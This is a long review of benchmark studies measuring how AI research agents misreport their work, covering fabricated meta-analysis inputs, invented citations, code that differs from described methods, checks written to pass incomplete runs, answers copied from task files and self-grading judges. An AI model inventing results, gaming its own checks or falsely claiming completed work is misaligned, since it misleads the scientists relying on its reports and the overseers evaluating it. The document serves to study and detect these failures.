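Both runs come from a set of 800 that Fei and colleagues collected to find out where research agents fail. They built 100 tasks from published papers in seven fields, including biology, medicine and chemistry. For each task, the agent received the accepted view and an open question, but not the paper's conclusion. Thirty tasks had a computable target, such as a prediction error to beat, and the other 70 were open-ended. Eight models attempted each task once, with a four-hour limit. They had to plan the study, search for evidence where the task allowed it, run the analysis, write a paper and review it.

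Experts developed the 45 failure patterns by reading complete runs. Claude Opus 5, working as an agent, then judged all 800 runs. It could read the logs, code and data files and rerun calculations. On 50 runs that experts had also labelled, it found 81% of the failures they had marked, and 85% of the failures it reported matched theirs. A model that read only the transcript, in a single call, found 64%. Access to the files probably explains much of the difference, though the agent judge also had more detailed instructions.

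The table lists the patterns most relevant to unsupported claims, with one broader failure of self-review for comparison. The last column gives the lowest and highest percentages among the models, each of which made 100 runs.

| Failure pattern | Share of all runs | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Agent finds a severe flaw in its work but does not fix it | 82.5% | 60–92% |
| Code differs from the method described | 72.1% | 54–87% |
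| Claim has no code or log entry behind it | 60.5% | 46–77% |
| Report contains made-up method steps or citations | 39.0% | 14–66% |
| Made-up sources, or data of untraceable origin | 26.4% | 13–61% |
| Made-up metrics, data tables or charts | 15.6% | 3–36% |

The judge found the last pattern in 125 of the 800 runs, or about one in six. Fei and colleagues call it "empirically rare", but it is rare only compared with the other patterns, ranking 34th of the 45. Its frequency varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 each had three such runs, while Qwen3.7-Max had 36. Four models produced 107 of the 125 cases.

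A model that rarely invents results can still write unreliable reports. GPT-5-mini had six runs with made-up results but 66 with made-up method steps or citations, the most of any model. Fei and colleagues conclude that stronger models invent less evidence but make other unsupported claims at nearly the same rate. Their data support the first point better than the second, since the number of runs containing claims with no supporting evidence ranged from 46 for Sonnet 5 to 77 for Qwen3.7-Max.

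The instructions may have inflated these rates by encouraging the judge to include doubtful cases. An automatic checker normally rejected an analysis that listed fewer than 28 problems, and after a rejection the next attempt had to list at least five more. Fei and colleagues also report agreement with the experts only for all patterns combined, so the error in the 15.6% figure is unknown.

### A meta-analysis with made-up inputs

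Their main example of invented results is a meta-analysis that combined the results of earlier trials of weight gain over 42 days, apparently in chickens fed different amounts of an ingredient. The agent, running MiniMax-M3, needed the average and spread of weight gain in each group.

For one source, the web tool returned a message that it could not read these figures because they were in image-based tables, and added, "I cannot fabricate or estimate these numbers." The agent then wrote values for the missing averages into its code. In a comment on one trial, it wrote that it would "reconstruct" them by assuming that the control animals gained about 2,800 grams. It filled in the values for the other groups from this assumed baseline and fragments of the paper's text.

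The code next calculated Hedges' g, a standard measure of the difference between two groups:

g = (1 − 3/(4d − 1)) × (treated mean − control mean) / pooled standard deviation

Here d is the total number of animals minus two, and the first factor is a small correction for small samples. Suppose the control mean is 2,800 grams and the standard deviation is 240. If the agent types in an assumed mean of 2,870 for the treated group, g is about +0.29 and the feed appears to help, but if it types in 2,730, g is about −0.29 and the feed appears to harm.

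The report gave a g of +0.29 at a 5% dose (95% confidence interval −0.07 to +0.94) and a significant negative effect at 15% (g = −2.55, p = 0.047). The confidence interval accounts for chance variation between animals and trials, but not for the possibility that nobody measured the averages. The p-value is also so close to the usual 0.05 threshold that a slightly different assumption might have made the result non-significant.

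Fei and colleagues treat the case as borderline because some groups had real published values and the agent openly called the step a reconstruction. Meta-analysts do sometimes estimate missing figures, for instance by measuring a published graph, but those estimates are based on measured values. In this run, the conclusion about dose still depended on made-up averages. As with the simulated counts, a reader could detect this only by checking the inputs, because a program really did calculate the reported effect sizes.

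### Three benchmarks and what their scores measure

*BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can repeat the analyses of 20 published biology studies. The agent receives the research objective, the raw data and instructions on which methods to use. It must produce 138 files across the 20 tasks, such as count tables and lists of changed genes. A program compares each file with the published one and passes it if it is close enough to preserve the main biological meaning. Koch and colleagues set this threshold with the help of experts.

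The best of 13 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.48, and the weakest scored 0.00. Averaged over all models, 30% of the files made directly from raw data passed, compared with 44% of those two steps away and 24% of those three or more steps away. The rise at the second step is unexpected because errors should accumulate. The second-step files may have been easier to match, or a later table may sometimes be right even when an earlier one is wrong.

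As in the chemistry tests, a mismatch does not show why a file is wrong, and even a sound analysis can fail if it uses a different method. Claude Opus 5 lost marks on three tasks because it formatted some files incorrectly. Koch and colleagues had a language model tag the failures in each run, and one tag was "synthetic or placeholder outputs". The tag was more common among the lowest-scoring attempts but did not affect the score.

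*OmicsBench* (Shaked and Nagisetty, 2026) divides 97 analyses into 662 smaller questions, which the agent answers in order in one session. Fixed programs compare the answers with a key and recognise alternative names for genes and other biological entities. Twelve models averaged between 0.43 and 0.57 without feedback. When the agent could retry answers that scored below 0.7, up to three attempts, the averages rose to between 0.54 and 0.67. Every model did worse on questions that depended on its earlier answers.

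Shaked and Nagisetty also had Claude Opus 5 examine failed attempts at 150 of the questions. The most common problem was submitting far too many or too few results, often after filtering them incorrectly. Some agents wrote entire answers from memory. Made-up or placeholder output accounted for 20% of the failure labels for Grok 4.3, but at most 7% for any other model. These percentages are shares of the labels on failed attempts, so they don't measure how often agents invented answers. Nobody examined the successful attempts, where an answer from memory would have received full marks if it happened to be right.

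*BioAgent Bench* (Fa, Čuljak and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on ten standard analyses, including finding disease-causing gene variants and identifying the microbes in a sample. A language model grades how many steps the agent completed. It is given the final table and the names of the files the agent produced, but not the full log, and its instructions prioritize completing the steps over numerical accuracy. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 100% of the steps, and three other models, all since superseded, exceeded 90%.

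Fa and colleagues then tampered with the inputs and read the logs themselves. In one set of tests, they added a decoy file that the agent should have ignored. The agent used the wrong data in two of the ten tasks. In one, it loaded every file with a certain ending and so included an extra organism. In the other, it searched a database of viruses when the task called for bacteria. The programs ran correctly both times, but their results did not answer the question.

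In a second set of tasks, Fa and colleagues corrupted some of the input data. The agent noticed the problem in seven of the ten tasks, but in at least four of those it carried on, sometimes by downloading other data. In a cystic fibrosis task, it didn't notice that the sample descriptions had been scrambled and produced wrong results. They ran each test only once, so the rates of two in ten and seven in ten are rough estimates.

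Only the 100-task study routinely compares the report with the work behind it:

| Test | What the main result is based on | Can it detect an unsupported claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Fei and colleagues | Log, code, files and report | Yes, subject to the judge's errors |
| Koch and colleagues | Match between submitted and published files | No, but separate tags can flag made-up output |
| Shaked and Nagisetty | Match between answers and a key | No, except in the sample of failed attempts |
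| Fa and colleagues | Completed steps, judged from the final table and file names | No, but reading the logs revealed wrong inputs |

Koch and colleagues report that Kosmos, a research agent developed by their employer, Edison Scientific, has produced seven discoveries, three of which independently reproduced unpublished or preprinted findings. This is good evidence for those three findings, but it does not show what share of the statements in Kosmos's reports are accurate. To measure that share, experts have to check the statements one by one, using the code for data analyses, the cited papers for claims about the literature, and the whole body of evidence for interpretations.

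### Correct answers without the analysis

An agent can reach a correct answer without doing the analysis if the answer is in its training data, is in the task files or is easy to guess. When Shaked and Nagisetty allowed retries, agents tended to answer multiple-choice questions by guessing one option after another, so the researchers left 177 of the 662 questions out of their analysis of retries. With four options and three attempts, an agent that never repeats a guess will be right 75% of the time without opening the data.

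One task was to learn the solutions of equations from training examples, but Fei and colleagues found that notes in the task files stated the exact solution to one of the equations, sin(πx). The agent submitted that formula without reading the training data. The formula's error was close to zero, but Fei and colleagues marked the run invalid.

A grader that reads only the report can also reward work that never happened. In a task on historical texts, DeepSeek-V4-Pro claimed to have checked its results against a catalogue of 30 passages from one text and 14 from another. The code contained no catalogue, only 21 features with scores that the agent itself had assigned. A language-model grader that did not compare the report with the code gave the run full marks.

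A benchmark should withhold credit in such cases because its score is supposed to predict how an agent will do when nobody knows the answer, and a formula copied from the notes provides no evidence of that. Users can also be misled. A biologist may choose the next experiment from the list of changed genes, and a correct main finding does not help if the list came from data the agent made up. Pham and Hy (2026) also argue for judging the whole workflow instead of the final answer alone in *Evaluating Agentic Bioinformatics through Function, Evidence, and Validation*, a review of 109 biology agents and related systems.

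Grading is difficult because many questions have several valid methods. Fa and colleagues chose a language model as their grader partly because different programs can find gene variants in the same data. A benchmark can allow for this by accepting any program, as long as the agent ran a computation on the supplied data that could have produced the answer. If the log is incomplete, it is fair to mark the answer "unverified".

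Rerunning an agent's code is not always enough to establish how it got its answer. In a task on correcting errors in quantum computers, the agent had to search for the best arrangement of operations. Its program contained a working search but by default skipped it and printed a stored answer, so every rerun would give the same answer. The agent disclosed this in a code comment. It deserved no credit for a search in that run, but it would have made an unsupported claim only if it had reported that the search ran.

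## How do agents misreport the scientific literature?

Agents look up papers with tool calls, just as they run calculations. A search returns a list of records, each usually containing a title, authors, a link and a few lines of text. Another call can fetch the linked page. The model later writes a sentence and attaches a reference. As with numbers, the basic agent loop doesn't check the sentence or the reference against the tool outputs.

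Four errors can result:

- A non-existent reference describes a paper that nobody published.
- A reference with wrong details belongs to a real paper but has, for example, the wrong year, a missing author or another paper's link.
- A misattributed finding is a claim attached to a real paper that does not contain it.
- A never-run search or reading appears in the report but not in the execution log.

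### How each error arises

A model can write a reference without searching, because it learned the format in training. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) attributes invented references to training that favours plausible text over accurate text. It cites a finding by Walters and Wilder that 55% of references from GPT-3.5 and 18% from GPT-4, both now old models, were entirely made up. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports a test of ten models in which none of 3,030 responses contained a formal reference unless the prompt asked for one.

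Literature agents usually do get such a request. FINDER, a set of 100 report-writing tasks from *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), includes one that requires at least 30 references from peer-reviewed journals. If an agent's searches have found only 18 suitable papers, the model can search again, submit fewer than 30 references, or write the other 12 from memory.

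The search tool can also return a false record. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found a Google Scholar entry for a nonexistent paper on attacking language models, supposedly from a 2024 conference. An agent that copies this entry reports its tool output accurately, so the reference would match the log. Wrong details spread in the same way. Sakai and colleagues also found one database record with half a title, another without the first author, and a wrong preprint identifier that had spread to hundreds of later citations.

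Agents often misattribute findings because they have seen only part of a paper. Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, gave their agents one tool that returns relevant paragraphs from papers and another that returns a small language model's summary of a web page instead of the page itself. Other agents read only the abstract, which normally gives the main result but little about side effects or subgroups. If an agent's report describes those anyway, the details came from somewhere other than the abstract.

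Sometimes an agent cannot read the full paper because the page fails to load or stops at a paywall. It still has the title and a few lines from the search in its context, which are enough to write a plausible sentence about the paper. The agent that made up averages for its meta-analysis did so after its web tool failed to read the tables. Zhang and colleagues describe a run in which Perplexity Deep Research had to review 20 years of work on corrosion inhibitors using bibliographic databases. It could not access the databases, but it still filled its 11 planned chapters with text of its own.

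In another run, the user asked for original studies of AI-based counselling and excluded review articles. The agent listed 24 references and claimed that all of them "have been cross-verified". Several links were dead or led to non-existent entries, and some of the real references were reviews.

### A real trial and a finding it did not report

In an invented example, a doctor asks an agent whether an antiseptic mouth rinse prevents pneumonia in patients on ventilators. The agent's search returns the title of a randomised trial in 300 patients and one paragraph from the article, which includes the sentence "Earlier studies found that such rinses halved the rate of pneumonia." Without opening the article, the agent writes, "A randomised trial of 300 patients found that the rinse halved the rate of pneumonia," and gives a correct reference for the trial.

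The paragraph came from the article's introduction. In the trial itself, 18 of 150 patients who used the rinse developed pneumonia (12%), compared with 27 of 150 who did not use it (18%). The risk ratio is 0.12/0.18 = 0.67 (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 1.16). The rate was a third lower with the rinse rather than half, and the data are compatible with anything from a 62% reduction to a 16% increase.

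An agent that had read the results could have written, "Pneumonia was less common with the rinse (12% against 18%), but the difference could be due to chance." If it had read only the paragraph, it could have reported that the article mentions earlier studies in which the pneumonia rate halved.

Zhang and colleagues report a case in which an agent applied a source's figure to the wrong subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research had to estimate the Chinese market for carbon contact strips, which carry current from the overhead line to metro trains. It assumed six replacements a year, a figure from a 2017 report on high-speed trains. It had also found and cited a 2023 paper on strip wear in the Guangzhou metro, but did not use the paper for the estimate.

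### Tests of agents that write literature reports

Jung and colleagues built their benchmark, SciConBench, from 9,214 Cochrane reviews, in which experts collect and weigh the studies on a medical question. The agent gets the question and has to write a one-paragraph conclusion. The harness tries to block the review itself and anything published after it, because an agent could otherwise copy the answer. Language models then split the agent's paragraph and the experts' conclusion into single facts and compare them:

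precision = (share of the agent's facts that the review supports) × (1 − share that it contradicts)

recall = share of the experts' facts that the agent's paragraph covers

The final score, F1, is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If an agent states 20 facts, of which the review supports nine and contradicts one, its precision is 0.45 × 0.95 = 0.43. If it covers four of the experts' ten facts, its recall is 0.40 and its F1 is about 0.41.

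In the September 2026 round, on 185 recent reviews, GPT-6.1 Sol, the best current model, scored 0.411, and six other new models scored between 0.299 and 0.324. In the original test of eight systems, OpenAI's o3-deep-research scored highest, at 0.337, and reached 0.508 when it could open the review. The experts' conclusions scored 0.95, so the grading alone doesn't explain the low scores.

In these figures, a fact counts as unsupported when the Cochrane review does not contain it, even if the paper the agent cited does, so they are not rates of misreporting. For example, o3-deep-research wrote that large trials of early surgery for brain haemorrhage, such as STICH and STICH II, found no significant improvement in survival or recovery. Jung and colleagues list this as an error because the review concluded that surgery may help, but the sentence could still be an accurate account of the two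 trials.

The logs provide more direct evidence. Jung and colleagues read 20 of them and found that in 18, the agent made mistakes in combining its evidence. Some agents claimed that a treatment works when the evidence was "very uncertain". Others gave precise effect sizes that were not in any retrieved source, although the standard instructions included "never fabricate content". Jung and colleagues do not report how many of the 18 logs contained invented effect sizes.

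The tool-call counts also show that some agents read little. With the reviews blocked, o3-deep-research opened almost eight pages per question, while Gemini 3 Pro opened about one page for every six questions. DR Tulu, a small open model built for literature research, made about 93% of its calls to the paragraph search and almost never opened a page.

Zhang and colleagues at the technology company OPPO sorted the failures in about 1,000 agent reports into 14 types. The most common type, at 19% of all failures, was what they call "strategic content fabrication", meaning plausible but unfounded methods, data, cases or references. Another 16% of failures were due to too little searching and 9% to missing verification. The label "strategic" is not evidence that the agents fabricated content intentionally.

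Language models did much of this sorting, and they can mistake recent facts for fabrications. In a sample analysis from the paper, which is dated December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro labeled two dates in July 2025 "entirely false future events".

FINDER also measures misattributed findings. A language model extracts each statement that has a link and decides whether the linked page supports it. The page supported 66% of these statements for o3-deep-research and 57% for Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research. Perplexity's agent scored only 5%, but this figure is doubtful because the agent also averaged 29 supported statements per report. Both figures can be right only if a typical report had more than 500 linked statements or a few reports were extremely long.

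### Non-existent references in published papers

Counts from conferences show how many invented references are published, but not how many came from agents, because an author may instead have used a chatbot or copied a false database record by hand.

Sakai and colleagues checked all papers from three large language-technology conferences, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP. In 2024, 20 papers (0.28%) had at least one non-existent reference. The number rose to 275 (2.59%) in 2025, with more than half of them at EMNLP, the last of the three conferences that year. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) cites an analysis that found fabricated references in at least 53 (1%) of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference.

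There is less data for 2026. The same paper cites a count of more than 50 invented references in submissions under review at ICLR 2026, another large machine-learning conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) covers published papers, but in computing education rather than AI. At that field's SIGCSE Technical Symposium, non-existent references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026, spread over seven publications.

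The largest count of non-existent references comes from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, who searched for the titles of 111 million references. Some real references also fail to match, because of typing errors or obscure sources, so Zhao and colleagues measured the unmatched share before language models were widely used and counted only the rise above it. By August 2025 the rise was 0.39% of references on the preprint server arXiv and 0.27% in PubMed Central, a collection of journal articles. They estimate 146,932 non-existent references across four collections in 2025, assuming the trend up to August continued.

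Most affected papers had only a few non-existent references among many real ones, which makes the non-existent ones hard to notice. Zhao and colleagues also compared 2,241 biology preprints with their published journal versions and found that 85.3% of the non-existent references remained.

### What each check can and cannot catch

| Check | Non-existent reference | Wrong details | Misattributed finding | Never-run search or reading |
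|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the link or identifier | Caught if the link is dead | Caught if the link is the wrong detail and is dead | Missed | Missed |
| Match title, authors and year to a database | Caught unless the database has a false record | Caught if the check compares every field | Missed | Missed |
| Compare the source's text with the sentence | Caught, as there is no text to find | Usually missed | Caught if the check uses the right passage | Missed |
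| Read the execution log | Suspected if no tool returned the record | Caught if the tool's record was right | Shows which text the agent had | Caught |

Someone checking a reference has to open its identifier, such as a DOI (a permanent code for a publication), and compare the title on the page with the title in the reference. Opening the link is the easiest check, but a working link is weak evidence that the cited article exists. One EMNLP 2025 paper cited a non-existent article on conversational agents for language learning, and the link opened a real paper on a different topic.

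Database matching has to tolerate small differences. Sakai and colleagues scored each pair of titles as 1 − d/L, where d is the number of single-character edits that turn one title into the other and L is the length of the longer title. They flagged a reference if no title in their databases scored at least 0.9. A 60-character title can therefore differ by six edits and still match, so a reference with "decreases" in place of "increases" in its title would not be flagged.

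The method also often raises false alarms. It flagged 2,950 papers, but a manual search confirmed a non-existent reference in 295. A paper with one flagged reference had a 5% chance of containing a non-existent one, compared with 77% for a paper with four or more.

Zhao and colleagues compared only titles, so they did not count wrong authors or years. They also accepted a title if Google Scholar had a clear match or showed several papers citing it. An invented reference that other authors have copied can pass that test, which is one reason their estimate may be too low.

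Another option is to ask several models for references and keep the ones they agree on. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, accuracy rose from 16.5% to 95.6% when at least three models gave the same reference. Agreement helps to establish that a paper exists, but not what it found.

Testing for a misattributed finding takes much more work. The checker has to split the sentence into single claims, find the relevant passage for each one and decide whether the passage supports it, contradicts it or does neither. Two doctors did this for Jung and colleagues, comparing 129 facts with Cochrane reviews. They agreed on only 69% of the facts, and each fact took about six minutes. The language model that graded the benchmark agreed with the doctors about as often as they agreed with each other, so it is a reasonable substitute for one doctor, but its judgments are as uncertain as a doctor's.

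The result also depends on which passage the checker uses. In the mouth rinse example, a language model given only the retrieved paragraph might well approve the sentence, because the paragraph contains the word "halved". The model should reject the sentence if it is given the results section. The execution log would show a search but no call to open the article, which is a good reason to check the article itself.

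## How much of a machine-written paper can be traced to its experiments?

An agent that writes a whole paper plans the study, runs the code, reads the literature and reports the results, so its paper can contain every kind of unsupported claim described so far. The first findings came in 2025, when Beel, Kan and Baumgart evaluated Sakana AI's first AI Scientist. According to a summary by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, the three found made-up numerical results in the system's manuscripts, and experiments that did not support the stated conclusions.

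*MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports that coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in 80% of cases, a figure later papers often quote. The researchers tested a single agent, Claude Code running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on ten machine-learning tasks they chose by hand, and the figure refers to eight of them. With so few tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from 44% to 97%. A language-model judge found that the results reported for those eight tasks came from synthetic or placeholder data. In one run, the agent simulated results after the experiment failed. It made up results even when its instructions ruled this out.

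Chen, Xiong and colleagues compared two agents that write whole papers, their own MLR-Agent and the second version of the AI Scientist, on the same ten tasks. More than half of MLR-Agent's papers and nearly all of the AI Scientist's contained faked experimental results. Human annotators confirmed these cases but looked only at evidence that two language models had flagged. They could therefore reject false alarms but would probably not have found cases that both models missed. All the models in these tests are now several generations old.

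### 135 papers on open problems

*Into the Unknown*, the benchmark by Lee and colleagues, tests much newer models on problems without a known answer. Ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed follow-ups to 15 of their own papers. As far as they knew, nobody had published any of these follow-ups. The topics include quantum computing, plasma physics, computational chemistry and materials science. One task is to find out how much hardware noise a quantum-computing method can tolerate before its output fails.

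Each of nine agents received the original paper, its code and data, and a description of the follow-up, and had to submit a new paper with its own code and logs. There was no time limit, and six of the tasks came with eight H200 graphics processors. If an agent stopped early, the researchers relaunched it to review its work, for up to five rounds.

A language-model judge, GPT-6 Astra, graded the papers against detailed lists of criteria that Claude Opus 5 drafted and the scientists corrected. The integrity criteria cover points such as whether reported numbers trace to the logs and whether the code implements the method in the paper. On average, about 18 integrity criteria counted toward each paper's result, and a paper passed only if it met all of them. The agents knew these rules from the task description. The judge graded each paper four times, and a paper met a criterion if it was marked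 as meeting it in at least three of the four gradings.

| Agent's model | Papers passing the integrity check (of 15) | Integrity criteria met | Paper and code disagree | Numbers contradict the evidence | False claims of completed work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 97.8% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 88.7% | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90.4% | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 66.5% | 15 | 13 | 9 |
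| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65.3% | 15 | 12 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 | 64.6% | 13 | 13 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 59.5% | 12 | 14 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57.4% | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54.4% | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| All | 21 | | 90 | 85 | 68 |

The last three columns count papers, and a paper can appear in more than one of them. Other problems were less common: agents used held-out test data during development in 23 papers, and in two papers they presented results typed into the code as if a program had computed them. The published categories include only two problems across GPT-6 Astra's four failed papers, so the reasons for at least two of those failures are unclear.

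When Lee and colleagues lowered the pass mark to 90% of the criteria, 13 of Astra's papers passed, as did nine each from GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. The other six agents still had no passing papers, so the strict pass mark does not explain their zeros. Newer models did not always do better, since Claude Opus 5 met fewer criteria than Claude Opus 4.8.

A paper can falsely claim that all its planned experiments were completed even if every result it reports is genuine. In one case, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings each, but its launch script included them at only one setting. The agent then wrote a program to check that every run had finished, using the launch script's list instead of the original plan. The program reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned runs had never started.

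Lee and colleagues read 64 run records from an earlier set of 105 papers and found checks that were too lenient in 58 of them. In 21, the agent had replaced required work with something smaller or easier without permission.

Failed research is a separate problem from misreporting, because a paper can report a failure accurately. Only one of the 135 papers was complete, and none met the scientists' standards. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol found that its method performed worse than the existing one on all three additional materials. It stopped trying to improve the method and based the paper on these results.

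### How much depends on the judge?

GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and the best-performing agent, so it graded its own papers. Lee and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of scientists who reviewed papers by three other agents. Astra and the scientists agreed on all 41 points about whether a paper had met its research goal. But the researchers asked the scientists about goals, weaknesses and quality, and did not ask them to compare the papers with the logs, so this agreement does little to confirm Astra's verdicts on integrity.

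Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the papers again, using the same instructions and criteria. Claude passed 12 of them on integrity, whereas GPT-6 Astra had passed six. The judges agreed on 22 papers, and Claude passed seven of the eight on which they disagreed. If the two were equally strict, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 7% of the time. Comparing individual criteria gives stronger evidence that Claude was more lenient. The share of criteria it failed was, on average, 5.4 percentage points lower per paper than Astra's (p = 0.014).

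Compared with Astra, Claude was most lenient towards models from its own developer, Anthropic. The failure rate it recorded was 8.6 points lower than Astra's for those models, 2.2 points lower for OpenAI's and 3.8 points lower for the open-weight models. This could be favouritism, but with only 30 papers the differences between the groups could also be chance. The judges also ran in different harnesses, which may account for part of the gap.

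Both judges ranked the three groups in the same order, with OpenAI's agents failing the fewest criteria, so the ranking is better supported than the pass rates. This test doesn't justify doubling the benchmark's 21 passes, because the sample deliberately included papers that Astra had passed and left out those with the largest files. Nobody has reviewed the disagreements by hand, so it is unknown which judge was right more often.

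### Tracing individual numbers

The judge looked at only a few numbers per paper, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues sampled 256 numbers from 18 papers and searched for each in the agent's result files. They excluded 45 that were settings or extraction errors. Of the remaining 211, they could trace 158 but not the other 53.

This sample deliberately included many numbers that an automatic checker had already matched to a source, so it overstates how much of a typical paper is traceable. After correction, roughly two-thirds of the numbers were traceable in one group of papers and three-quarters in the other. These are rough estimates from few papers, but they suggest that about a quarter to a third of the reported results had no proper source in the files.

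Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%, or 81% after weighting) appeared in the files, but for a different experiment, metric or run. Typically, the paper reported a standard deviation as a mean, or the result of a single run as an average over several. The other six had no matching source, though this does not prove that the agent invented them.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that these agents misattribute real numbers far more often than they invent them. The 81% is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the result files contain thousands of numbers and an invented value can easily match one by accident. When the researchers shifted reported numbers slightly to make them certainly wrong, 88% of the shifted values still matched something in the files. A sample made up entirely of invented numbers could therefore produce a split close to 47 and six.

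The locations of the matches are more convincing evidence. Most matches were to a related result, such as the same measure for the baseline method, and only a few were to an unrelated line such as a timer. Careless reporting would produce this pattern, while accidental matches would be more scattered. But the paper gives examples of these patterns without counting them, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

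The labels are fairly reliable. Two members of the research team independently labelled 48 of the numbers and agreed on 41. After the first annotator corrected four labels that broke the written rules, the two agreed on 45.

### Are real numbers compatible with false claims of completed work?

The 68 papers with false claims of completed work are consistent with the finding that most unsupported numbers were real. The 68 are whole papers containing at least one such claim, while the 81% is a share of the unsupported numbers in a sample. A paper that overstates its repetitions counts among the 68 even if every result in its tables is correct.

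The labelled sample also left out whole numbers, which excluded most claims about how much work an agent had done. Claims without numbers, such as "We repeated the analysis on a second dataset", could not be sampled either, so an agent could make many false ones without raising the count of unsupported numbers.

In Alfaqeeh and colleagues' study, the judge failed papers on 52% of the criteria about whether code and paper matched, 38% of those about tracing numbers and 26% of those about what the agent had executed, but only 1% of those about results typed into the code. This suggests that agents usually ran experiments and then described them inaccurately, though the judge may have missed some invented results.

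There would be a real conflict if the tables in the 68 papers were filled with results from experiments that never ran. Such numbers should have no source, and the annotators found only six without one, though an unknown number of others may have matched something by accident. But the sample contains just 53 unsupported numbers from 18 papers, so a few papers in the benchmark could still consist largely of invented results. Annotators could settle the question by recording whether numbers from the 68 papers belong to experiments that ran.

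### Why do most papers fail if most numbers are right?

A paper contains many numbers, and a single bad one can be enough to make it unreliable. If each number has a probability p of being unsupported, independently of the others, the probability that a paper with n numbers contains at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Alfaqeeh and colleagues counted 14,577 numbers in 99 of the papers, or about 147 per paper. If 1% of the numbers were unsupported, about 77% of the papers would contain at least one unsupported number (1 − 0.99¹⁴⁷ ≈ 0.77).

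The result depends strongly on how many numbers a paper contains. The four GPT-6 Astra papers in the count averaged 28 numbers each, and the 14 Claude Opus 5 papers averaged 236.

| Share of numbers unsupported | Paper with 28 numbers | Paper with 147 numbers | Paper with 236 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% | 14% | 21% |
| 1% | 25% | 77% | 91% |
| 5% | 76% | over 99% | over 99% |

An agent that reports fewer results has fewer chances to get one wrong. This may have helped Astra a little in the benchmark, but four papers are too few to show how many numbers it usually reports. The judge also did not check every number, which limits the advantage of reporting fewer.

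Errors are not independent. If an agent reads the wrong column of a results file, ten numbers in a table can be wrong at once. Suppose numbers come in blocks of ten that are either all right or all wrong, and each block has a 1% chance of being wrong. A paper with 147 numbers has about 15 blocks, so its chance of containing an error is about 14%, compared with 77% if each number had an independent 1% chance of being wrong. In both cases, 1% of all numbers are wrong on average. A count of failed papers therefore cannot be converted into an error rate per number without knowing how the errors cluster.

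Based on the human labels, the actual rate of unsupported numbers is far above 1%. If a quarter of all numbers were unsupported and the errors were independent, almost every paper would contain many of them. Twenty-one papers still passed the integrity check, partly because the errors are concentrated in some agents' papers and partly because the judge examined only a few numbers in each. A pass therefore does not show that every number in a paper is traceable.

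### Traceable numbers from the wrong method

A number can be traced to a run and still be unsupported if the code for that run did something other than what the paper describes. In *Beyond Execution*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in agents' attempts to reproduce published machine-learning experiments. One task was to rebuild a system that retrieves documents and generates answers from them. The text generator would not compile, so the agent replaced it with a search for exactly matching text. The program ran and reached the expected scores without any training.

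As with made-up inputs, tracing the score to the log would not reveal the substitution, and only someone who read the code would discover it. Mismatches between paper and code were also the most common problem in *Into the Unknown*, though many were smaller, such as a different training schedule.

Yu and colleagues found at least one of five problems in 17 of 30 runs:

- In 16 runs, the agent did only part of the experiment. In one of these, it tested one of three required configurations.
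- In six, it changed the experimental conditions without reporting this. For example, it failed to download a pretrained text-summarisation model and trained one from scratch, so the comparison with the published results was no longer valid.
- In five, it replaced the core of the method.
- In four, a test at a small scale reversed the published finding. This is misleading only if the agent presents the result as a general one.
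- In two, it saved correct results under unexpected names, which is a formatting error.

The total of 17 is therefore not a count of false reports. The clearest cases are the five of the 30 runs that had a replaced method, and the 95% confidence interval for their share is about 6% to 35%. Yu and colleagues tested five systems, including a plain language model and Claude Code, but it is unclear from their main text which of them produced the 30 runs, so the figures cannot be used to rank agents.

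They also tested how much each of their safeguards contributed. Their system's average score was 44.2. It fell by 0.7 points when they turned off the comparison of results with the published numbers, and by 5.5 points when they turned off the check that the code and logs followed the intended experiment. The score measures the overall quality of a reproduction, not the number of substitutions caught, so this is only indirect evidence that comparing numbers misses most of the problem.

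## Why do agents report values their tools did not return?

Researchers can tell from a log that a reported value has no source, but seldom why the model wrote it. To find the cause, they have to change one part of the setup and see whether the answers change. Recent experiments of this kind point to three causes: the harness never runs the call, the tool returns something unusable, or the tool returns the right value but the agent answers from something else.

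Only the experiment on the last cause used scientific software, a geochemistry simulator. The others used weather services, calendars, company databases and ordinary files, and most of the models they tested are no longer current. These experiments give good evidence that a mechanism exists and that certain conditions make it more common, but their percentages do not predict how often a chemistry or biology agent will misreport.

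### The harness never runs the call

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested 13 models with simulated weather, calendar, medical and retail tools. Tool calls were ordinary text. The prompt instructed the model to write a line beginning "Action:" to call a tool and a line beginning "Final Answer:" when it had finished.

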